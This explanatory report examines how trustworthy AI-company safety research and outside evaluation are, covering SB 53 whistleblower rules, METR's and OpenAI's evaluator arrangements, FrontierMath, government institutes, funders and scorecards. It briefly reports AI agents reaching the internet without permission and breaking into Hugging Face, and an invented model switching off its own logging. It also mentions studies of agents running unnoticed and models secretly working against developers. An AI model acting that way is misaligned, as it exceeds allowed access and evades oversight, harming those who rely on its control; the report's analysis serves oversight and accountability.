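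SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly filled that gap in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees when they report violations of it, but protects only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage.

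A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the company can't punish her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who wins a case under these rules can recover her lawyers' fees.

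The researcher in the invented case, whose model switched off its own logging, would probably be a covered employee because she tests for this kind of behaviour. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and three runs in 200 might not be enough. Her case would be stronger if the company had broken the safety framework that the law requires it to publish, because that would violate the law.

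An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the same behaviour might have no protection under the catastrophic-risk rule, and the definition doesn't mention contractors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for lacking a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. The rules apply only to people employed under California law, so they do little for Google DeepMind's staff in London. In the European Union, the AI Act was due to add whistleblower protections in August 2026, and the EU's AI Office already had an anonymous reporting tool, according to Longterm Wiki.

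SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists, the public and outside researchers. Balesni's conversations with a board member and a senior executive might count as protected disclosures, depending on what he told them, but his messages to Greenblatt probably wouldn't. An employee who wants to ask an independent expert whether a result is dangerous before taking it to the attorney general therefore has to rely on her employer's permission.

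Internal reporting channels help only if people use them. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* quotes one insider who didn't know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. A dull assignment or a missed promotion is harder to challenge in court than a dismissal, and an employee may not be able to prove that it was connected to her report.

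## Evaluators, government institutes and universities

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years of safety and forecasting research there. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI models. She was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more effective outside it. The organisation she founded became METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack.

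Barnes no longer worked for a company that sold models, but she still needed access to them, and the companies decided whether she got it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained in 2024 that METR had tested some models informally before release, but that no company had formally committed to giving it access. Researchers who move to a government institute or a university similarly give up a stake in the company but come to depend on others, who may have their own interests.

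### METR's money and its access

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier companies' employees or donations made at their direction. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. An Anthropic employee could fund one of these with about 60,000 shares at the offer price, but METR would have to refuse. Anthropic's staff have pledged roughly $23 billion to charity, so METR's willingness to rule out their donations is some evidence that it values its independence.

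METR does accept free use of the companies' models and describes the amount as significant. Donors could probably replace the free use, but not access to unreleased models.

METR has described some effects of this dependence. In early 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. The companies couldn't veto the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each could silently withdraw from the study before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the exit option and how hard it contested redactions.

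Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, though it would be worrying if flattering claims were held to a lower standard. Letting companies withdraw without telling the public is a bigger problem, because silence is informative only when the public knows who had something to report. Readers of METR's report know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth began and dropped out.

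METR has since disagreed with a company in public. It reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and could redact any of it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

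Anthropic redacted more from this second piece of work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. An evaluator with deep access learns more confidential information that could be redacted, so readers may see less of the evidence behind a better-informed judgement.

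METR's reviews have also changed what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences. Changing a document is a modest effect on decisions, and METR has no power to delay a release.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its confidentiality rules also cover private information about funding and its dealings with companies. When METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which company made it. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but the rules leave outsiders relying on METR to disclose its own conflicts of interest.

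### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

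The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would have protected secrets but also made the evaluator depend on a single company.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later.

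| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's general practice is to offer payment, but METR takes none |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share most information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
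| Veto | None | None over full reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Delay | METR publishes without approval, after any redactions | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic has pledged to use outside evaluators, but the pledge doesn't name METR | Short terms, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |

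Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

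OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Suppose the invented researcher tells Apollo that her result, 3 runs in 200, never reached the executives. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That would give readers a hint, but only if she could reach Apollo in the first place. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that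 it expects to deepen the relationships.

The subjects are also narrow. Apollo is testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get source code, training data and unreleased models to answer these important questions. But as thezvi points out, none of the four firms is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

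Anthropic's agreement with METR is clearly better on honest reporting and freedom of inquiry, but it covers only one evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right of approval with new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This may prevent beginners' mistakes, but it also means that a new evaluator has to keep the company happy until it earns the right to publish criticism without approval.

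Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. Banks don't choose their examiners, and the examiners' agency can punish the banks. The Gujarat reform also stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. Both AI companies still choose their own evaluators.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators that sell their services find it harder to avoid such dependence. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to pay outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable result, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

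Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for frontier companies and governments, has described its conflict of interest in unusual detail. Its staff worked with the research institute RAND on a ranked list of priorities for AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that several recommendations, including new auditing protocols, could expand the market for what Irregular sells. The ranking came from more than 20 outside experts, but Irregular's staff had helped design the interviews. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the conflicted authors. This is more useful than disclosure alone, because the reviewers could demand changes before publication.

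Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has ties to two frontier companies. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like consulting than an audit. Consulting can still make models safer, and staff may act on it faster than on a public report.

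### FrontierMath

An evaluator can also lose trust over its funding, even if no one shows that its results were wrong. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a test of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

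Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented disclosure until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but the model, the set of problems and the computing power differed from those in OpenAI's test. The secrecy caused the damage, because the mathematicians couldn't decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI, and early readers couldn't ask who had seen the answers.

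Epoch then published an account of who owned and could see the problems, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do worse on these. A set this small can detect blatant cheating but could easily miss a modest advantage. If a model solved 30% of 250 shared problems and 20% of the 50 others, the 10-point gap could still be luck, because it would have to be about 12 points to be statistically significant.

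Announcing the money at the start would have avoided most of this. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* describes a 2024 programme in which Anthropic openly offered to pay outside developers for new tests. The developers might still have been biased, but anyone using the tests could know about that risk.

### Government institutes

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own soon afterwards. Neither began with the power to demand a model or stop a release. The British institute advertised annual funding of about £66 million in 2025, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. The British budget would cover about half a day of Anthropic's computing commitments for the next year.

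Ministers can change a government institute's purpose, even though companies can't buy shares in it. In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new focus may suit the institute's expertise, but any researcher there who thought bias was the most important harm had less freedom to study it. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, which made the government a possible customer of a company whose models it tests.

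In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, less capable than American ones and much easier to misuse. The result may well be right, but it suited a department that promotes American business. CAISI would give better evidence of honest reporting if it published an unwelcome finding about an American model just as prominently.

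The institutes have also depended on companies for access. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test models before release, five months after agreeing to do so. Access improved later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes continuing tests by both institutes and says that their feedback has helped the company improve its defences. This is some evidence that the institutes affect decisions, though it comes from the company. Companies have a reason to cooperate because the institutes can offer expertise in intelligence and cyberattacks that few nonprofits have. Relying on Anthropic for access didn't stop British testers from reporting the Claude incident that the company's own assessment didn't cover.

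People move between the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic the same year. An institute that refused to hire anyone from a frontier company would find it hard to recruit people who understand frontier models. Departures are probably a larger risk than hires, because a tester on a civil service salary may be hoping for a job at the company whose model she is testing. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

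### Universities

Tenure protects a professor who publishes a result that embarrasses OpenAI, but doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the work in a university laboratory. They don't have tenure, and many of them will apply for jobs at AI companies.

Professors have ties to the companies too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could establish, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Some academics also hold posts at the companies. Zico Kolter, for example, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs OpenAI's safety committee. His students can learn how a frontier company makes decisions, but a student planning to criticise OpenAI might reasonably look for another supervisor.

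Universities usually manage researchers' financial ties to companies through disclosure. MIT (2017) counts pay, sponsored travel and shares from one company together, and advises, "When in doubt-disclose." In complex cases, the official in charge may be the researcher's head of department or dean, who knows the research but may also hope that the same company will pay for a new laboratory. Someone without fundraising duties would be a better judge.

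Academia also rewards novelty, so a student who confirms that a company's published safety test works may struggle to get the result into a leading conference. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research. That seems sensible, but promotion committees would have to value such work, and companies would have to give researchers enough access to reproduce their results.

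Quick, inexpensive methods are tempting for the same reasons. Bo and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers often use fixed benchmarks or simulated users to save time and money, at the risk of not measuring the harm in question. A professor who is free to study how a chatbot affects vulnerable people over a year may still choose a benchmark that her student can finish by the spring deadline.

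### A few large donors

Nonprofits and universities can avoid company money by turning to philanthropists, but only a few philanthropists fund AI safety on a large scale. The biggest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the early Anthropic investors who moved their stake into a nonprofit. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 2022, while he was still one of its chief executives, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

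None of this shows that anyone at Open Philanthropy favoured Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has barred its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on private information. Such rules stop an employee from profiting from a grant, but they can't remove conflicts of interest created by a marriage or a donor's past investments.

METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, but not Open Philanthropy. It also includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. METR bans donations from companies' current employees, a much narrower group than everyone who has made money from AI. Banning donations from the wider group might leave METR without enough money to operate.

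Relying on a few donors would be a problem even if they owned no shares. An evaluator with ten equal donors loses a tenth of its income if it offends one, while an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from a single donor may have to dismiss half its staff if it offends that donor. Donors also choose which questions to fund, so laboratories that look independent can share blind spots, much as in Holman and Bruner's model of industry funding. The bias may be towards overstating danger rather than favouring companies, because many of these donors give out of fear of an AI catastrophe, and a nonprofit that found the danger exaggerated might worry about its next grant.

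The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, which makes METR less dependent on philanthropists. But the institute has raised money from companies for other research. Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers that the institute launched in 2025. A grant from that fund is still more independent than one from Anthropic, as long as the institute alone chooses who gets it.

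| Setting | Honest reporting | Freedom of inquiry | Effect on decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Readers can't see what companies redacted or whether any left its pilot. | METR has broad access at Anthropic and a narrow subject at OpenAI. Companies control access to unreleased models. | METR's reviews led to expected changes in a risk report. No public case shows one stopping a release. |
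| Commercial evaluators | Irregular disclosed its interests in detail. Contracts are mostly private. | Clients usually set the task. How often they refuse a proposed question is unknown. | Clients may act on private advice, but outsiders can rarely check. |
| Government institutes | Both have published evaluations. How they choose which results to publish is unclear. | They have security expertise, but ministers have changed their subjects. | Anthropic credits them with improving its safeguards. Evidence from the institutes themselves would be stronger. |
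| Universities | Tenure protects professors, but not students or postdoctoral researchers. | Professors choose their questions, within limits set by grants, computing power and access. | Academics can influence companies by publishing, but nobody has to respond. |

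## Methods for combining the evidence

Someone judging a company may know who controls its board, what equity its staff hold, which promises it broke and why two researchers resigned. Some of these facts will probably support opposite conclusions. Several methods for weighing them have been published, and we test them here by applying them all to Larkfield, an invented frontier AI company that plans to release a model next week.

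### How severe is the conflict of interest?

The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) assesses the severity of a conflict by how likely a secondary interest is to sway a judgement and how much harm would follow. The likelihood depends on how much the interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences spread, and how accountable the person is to others.

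Suppose a typical member of Larkfield's safety team earns $350,000 a year and holds shares worth $1.5 million. The committee's chapter for the National Academies advises comparing a financial interest with normal income in the profession. If a bad test result delayed the launch and the shares fell by 10%, she would lose $150,000, or about five months' pay. She has also worked at Larkfield for four years and has lunch with the people whose launch she might delay. She has little discretion when an automated test counts refusals, but a lot when she reads 200 transcripts and decides which ones show deception. A doctor running a drug trial has similar discretion when deciding which side effects to attribute to the drug.

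The possible harm is also serious, because millions of people will use the model, and both public safety and the integrity of the research are at stake. Her report goes to a panel of executives who own more shares than she does. The committee held that review reduces the danger only if the reviewers are effective, independent and free of conflicts themselves, so review by this panel does little to reduce it.

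Larkfield's team therefore has a severe conflict on nearly every factor, but the framework also shows which factors are easy to change. Larkfield can't undo four years of friendships in a week, but in an afternoon it could set the scoring rules before anyone sees the results and arrange for someone without shares to grade the transcripts.

The framework has no weights or cut-offs, so two careful people could agree on all six factors and still disagree about whether this team should test the model. The committee had little evidence to base weights on. It thought nobody could run randomised trials of different financial relationships, though the Gujarat trial did something close to that with auditors a few years later.

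The committee recommended that, as a general rule, nobody with a financial interest in the outcome should conduct research on human participants. It allowed rare exceptions, such as for a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and may be needed to use it safely. At a frontier company, a similar rule would exclude almost everyone who knows how to run the tests, so the exception would become normal practice. The framework also barely covers freedom of inquiry, since a team with no conflict of interest could still get no computing power.

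### What a scorecard measures

A scorecard grades many organisations on the same list of questions. The main one for AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts (six academics and the head of a group that campaigns for AI regulation) graded the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

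| Company | Overall grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Information sharing, B+ | Existential safety, D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Information sharing, B- | Existential safety, D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Safety frameworks, C- | Existential safety, F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Current harms, C- | Three domains, F |
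| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Current harms, C- | Two domains, F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Safety frameworks and information sharing, D | Three domains, F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Current harms and information sharing, D- | Four domains, F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Information sharing, D- | Five domains, F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Small differences in the overall grades mean little. On the scale of 0 to 4.3, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 because the table rounds down, and the same document gives it a C+ elsewhere.

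An average can also hide a disabling fault. Suppose Larkfield earned a B+ (3.3) in five domains and an F in governance, because its chief executive can overrule everyone. Its average of 2.75, a B-, would put it ahead of all nine real companies, even though good testing achieves little if one person can ignore the results. Using the lowest grade instead would catch this, but then one harsh grader could ruin a company's score. We would keep the average for rough comparisons and list in advance the few faults that no other strength can make up for.

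The Index also covers more than whether a company is a good setting for safety research. For example, it grades watermarking, user privacy and military contracts. Company structure, which includes who can overrule whom, is one of four governance indicators. If a grader weighted those four equally, company structure would make up about 4% of the overall grade.

Because the graders relied mainly on public documents, companies that write well had an advantage. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are true, may undervalue safety culture, and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. If two companies ran identical tests but only one published a detailed account, it would get the better grade. It deserves some credit, since outsiders can check what it published. But Boeing's safety policies looked much better on paper than they did to the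 panel that interviewed its staff.

The timing of the latest edition provides a test of the method. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and outside testing. In May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and six weeks after the cutoff OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The graders couldn't have learned of the May incident from public documents. They noticed a related weakness because OpenAI had told them that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. They recommended assessing those risks earlier.

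The graders also considered conduct. They gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks, for instance, but lowered the company's governance grade because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and the other four companies didn't. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, replied that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That is a fair objection to grading Mistral on whether it stops users from removing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company had published no safety framework.

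### Updating on cheap and costly evidence

The conflict-of-interest framework and the Index both leave open how much a particular fact should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule answers this with a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from a trustworthy organisation ÷ chance of it from an untrustworthy one)

The percentages below are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that Larkfield is trustworthy. Larkfield's mission statement, which nearly any organisation would issue, multiplies these odds by only 1.06 (95% ÷ 90%). This raises the estimate to 51%, as we found earlier for such statements.

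Next, Larkfield delays a finished model for two months over a safety concern. If 40% of trustworthy organisations would do this but only 10% of untrustworthy ones would, the odds that Larkfield is trustworthy rise fourfold to about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. The delay alone would have taken the estimate to 80%, so the mission statement added only about one percentage point.

If Larkfield delayed only after an accident, the delay would be a weaker costly signal. Perhaps 30% of untrustworthy organisations would do the same, so the estimate would reach only 58%. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by a career advice nonprofit, advises applicants to look for large expenditures and other costly investments rather than rely only on company statements. It also warns that employees tend to believe in their company's decisions, so their opinions alone give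 a biased picture.

If an organisation didn't delay, that is evidence too. On the same figures, 60% of trustworthy organisations and 90% of untrustworthy ones wouldn't have delayed, so the estimated probability that the organisation is trustworthy would fall from 51% to 41%. This assumes that outsiders would have heard about a delay.

The percentages are the weak point of this method, because nobody has a list of frontier companies known to be trustworthy or untrustworthy from which to calculate them. The final estimate would be 68% if the delay were only twice as likely from a trustworthy organisation as from an untrustworthy one, and 86% if it were six times as likely. People who disagree about Larkfield can at least find out whether they disagree about this ratio. They should write down their ratios before they learn what the company did, because almost any outcome can seem like good evidence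 afterwards.

### Two reports, one source of access

Suppose two outside evaluators each publish a favourable report on Larkfield. Each evaluator would report favourably on 80% of trustworthy companies and 40% of untrustworthy ones, so one report doubles the odds that Larkfield is trustworthy and raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If the reports were independent, the second would double the odds again and raise the probability to 80%.

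But both evaluators read the same transcripts, which Larkfield chose. If Larkfield left out the worst ones, it misled both. So once the first report is favourable, the second is likely to be favourable whatever the company is like. If the chance of that is 95% when Larkfield is trustworthy and 90% when it isn't, the second report multiplies the odds by 1.06, as the mission statement did, and raises the estimate only from 67% to 68%.

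The second report would still be useful for catching mistakes in the first evaluator's analysis. But an evaluator who had interviewed staff, or tested the model without Larkfield's help, would add much more.

Scorecards overlap in the same way. For its Index, the Future of Life Institute took safety-framework indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates those frameworks. It also used the tracking of safety research by AI Lab Watch, another scorecard. 80,000 Hours' review, last revised in 2024, cites AI Lab Watch for ranking Anthropic first, OpenAI second and DeepMind third. The 2026 Index has the same order, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the Index draws on AI Lab Watch. Axios' news article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's findings and is not a separate assessment.

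### Larkfield on the three tests

A single estimate of "trustworthiness" can hide a disabling fault behind strengths in other areas, so the table below treats honest reporting, freedom of inquiry and effect on decisions separately. The last two columns give invented probabilities of seeing each fact at a company that passes the test and at one that fails it.

| Test | What we know about Larkfield | Section on this kind of evidence | If it passes | If it fails |
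| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reporting | It published a serious testing failure that no outsider knew about | Accident and incident inquiries | 30% | 10% |
| Honest reporting | A former researcher says it sat on an unfavourable paper | What staff report, from surveys to resignations | 10% | 40% |
| Honest reporting | Two evaluators with the same access reported favourably | Evaluators, government institutes and universities | 76% | 36% |
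| Freedom of inquiry | Its safety team got 8% of its computing power after a promise of 20% | Whether commitments held when they became costly | 15% | 45% |
| Freedom of inquiry | It promotes safety researchers mainly for papers and launches | Economic models of incentives, selection and nonprofit control | 40% | 60% |
| Effect on decisions | It delayed a finished model for two months | Whether commitments held when they became costly | 40% | 10% |
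| Effect on decisions | A board committee can halt releases but has no staff | Legal powers of boards, trusts and founders | 60% | 40% |

If we start each test at 50% and treat its rows as independent, Larkfield's chance of passing is 61% for honest reporting, 18% for freedom of inquiry and 86% for effect on decisions. Its chance of passing all three is at most 18%, the lowest of these figures, so the 55% average overstates it.

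The estimate for freedom of inquiry stays low even under more favourable assumptions. It rises only to 31% if 30% of companies that pass would also fall that far short on computing power. The estimate for honest reporting is much less certain because it depends heavily on the former researcher's claim. If documents showed that the claim was false, the estimate would rise from 61% to 86%, so checking the claim should come before reading another favourable report.

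The table omits staff shares, although they dominated the conflict-of-interest analysis. Nearly every frontier company pays its staff in shares, so this hardly distinguishes one company from another, but it does show which of Larkfield's results someone else needs to check.

### The dispute over joining frontier companies

Larkfield offers a job to a safety researcher who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People who share her fear disagree about whether she should accept.

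Those in favour of doing safety work at AI companies usually begin with access. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, had potential funders for a new nonprofit and briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic in 2025, and explains in *Career update* that he did so mainly because he expected to have the most impact in the near term at a company that trains large models. 80,000 Hours adds that insiders have more computing power and stronger collaborators, and can more easily see where the risks lie.

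The evidence for the argument from influence is weaker. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both did the work it praises after leaving OpenAI, so they show the value of having worked there more than the value of staying. 80,000 Hours' own review says that internal complaints probably won't make a difference in many cases and could backfire.

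Insiders may also be the first to know that something has gone wrong. Critics reply that companies can restrict the most alarming information to a few senior people, and that an employee can rarely raise a public alarm more than once.

The first objection to joining the company is that a new employee may change her mind without hearing a good argument, because her colleagues, salary and shares all give her reasons to think well of it. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, accepts much of this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He needs approval to write publicly about his work at Anthropic but can otherwise write freely, and says that losing this freedom would be a strong reason to leave.

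Critics also argue that respected safety researchers lend legitimacy to a company that doesn't deserve it. A commenter on the forum version of the 80,000 Hours review compared taking such a job to working for an oil company or on the Manhattan Project. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that, unlike an oil company, a careful AI project could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith tried to limit the problem by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started working there.

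Safety work may also speed up AI development by making models more useful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on human feedback, which made them easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but expects most other jobs at these companies to speed up dangerous development. It advises against those jobs unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership.

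Neither source is neutral. Carlsmith showed his essay to the communications staff of his old and new employers before publishing it. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has ties to Anthropic.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do things like share evidence of danger, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Someone who thinks every frontier company mainly speeds up the race will disagree. Who is right depends on how Anthropic behaves and how its rivals respond.

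Whether an organisation is good and whether one more safety researcher would help there are separate questions. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much worse than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to be there. Someone could also admire Anthropic and still think it already employs too many of the field's safety researchers, leaving everyone exposed to one company's mistakes. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously but joined Anthropic anyway.

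To see how the second question can matter, suppose our researcher would do work worth 10 units at Larkfield and 6 at a nonprofit that would otherwise leave the post empty. If she turns Larkfield down, its next choice would do work worth 8. By joining, she adds only 2 units, so the nonprofit is better. If Larkfield's next choice would do work worth 3, she adds 7 and should probably join. If Larkfield is so short of talent that it would hire both of them, she adds the full 10. Any harm from speeding up dangerous AI would have to be subtracted from these figures. 80,000 Hours thinks replacement is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, though it notes that fast hiring and high salaries suggest a shortage of talent.

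### Three people with different decisions

The researcher considering Larkfield's offer should worry most about the 18% estimate for freedom of inquiry, but it describes the whole company, and her own team may be different. She can ask how much computing power the team used last month, ask for her own allocation in writing, and talk to someone who recently left. If the answers are good, they should outweigh the company-wide estimate. She can also resign later, as long as she hasn't committed her unsold shares to a mortgage.

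A funder with $5 million has to consider what Larkfield would do without the money. Larkfield spends billions renting computers and could pay for the work itself, so even a perfect record on all three tests wouldn't make it a good recipient. The funder might achieve more by supporting an evaluator that gathers its own evidence, such as by interviewing former staff. If the funder already supports two evaluators that depend on Larkfield's transcripts, funding a third would add little.

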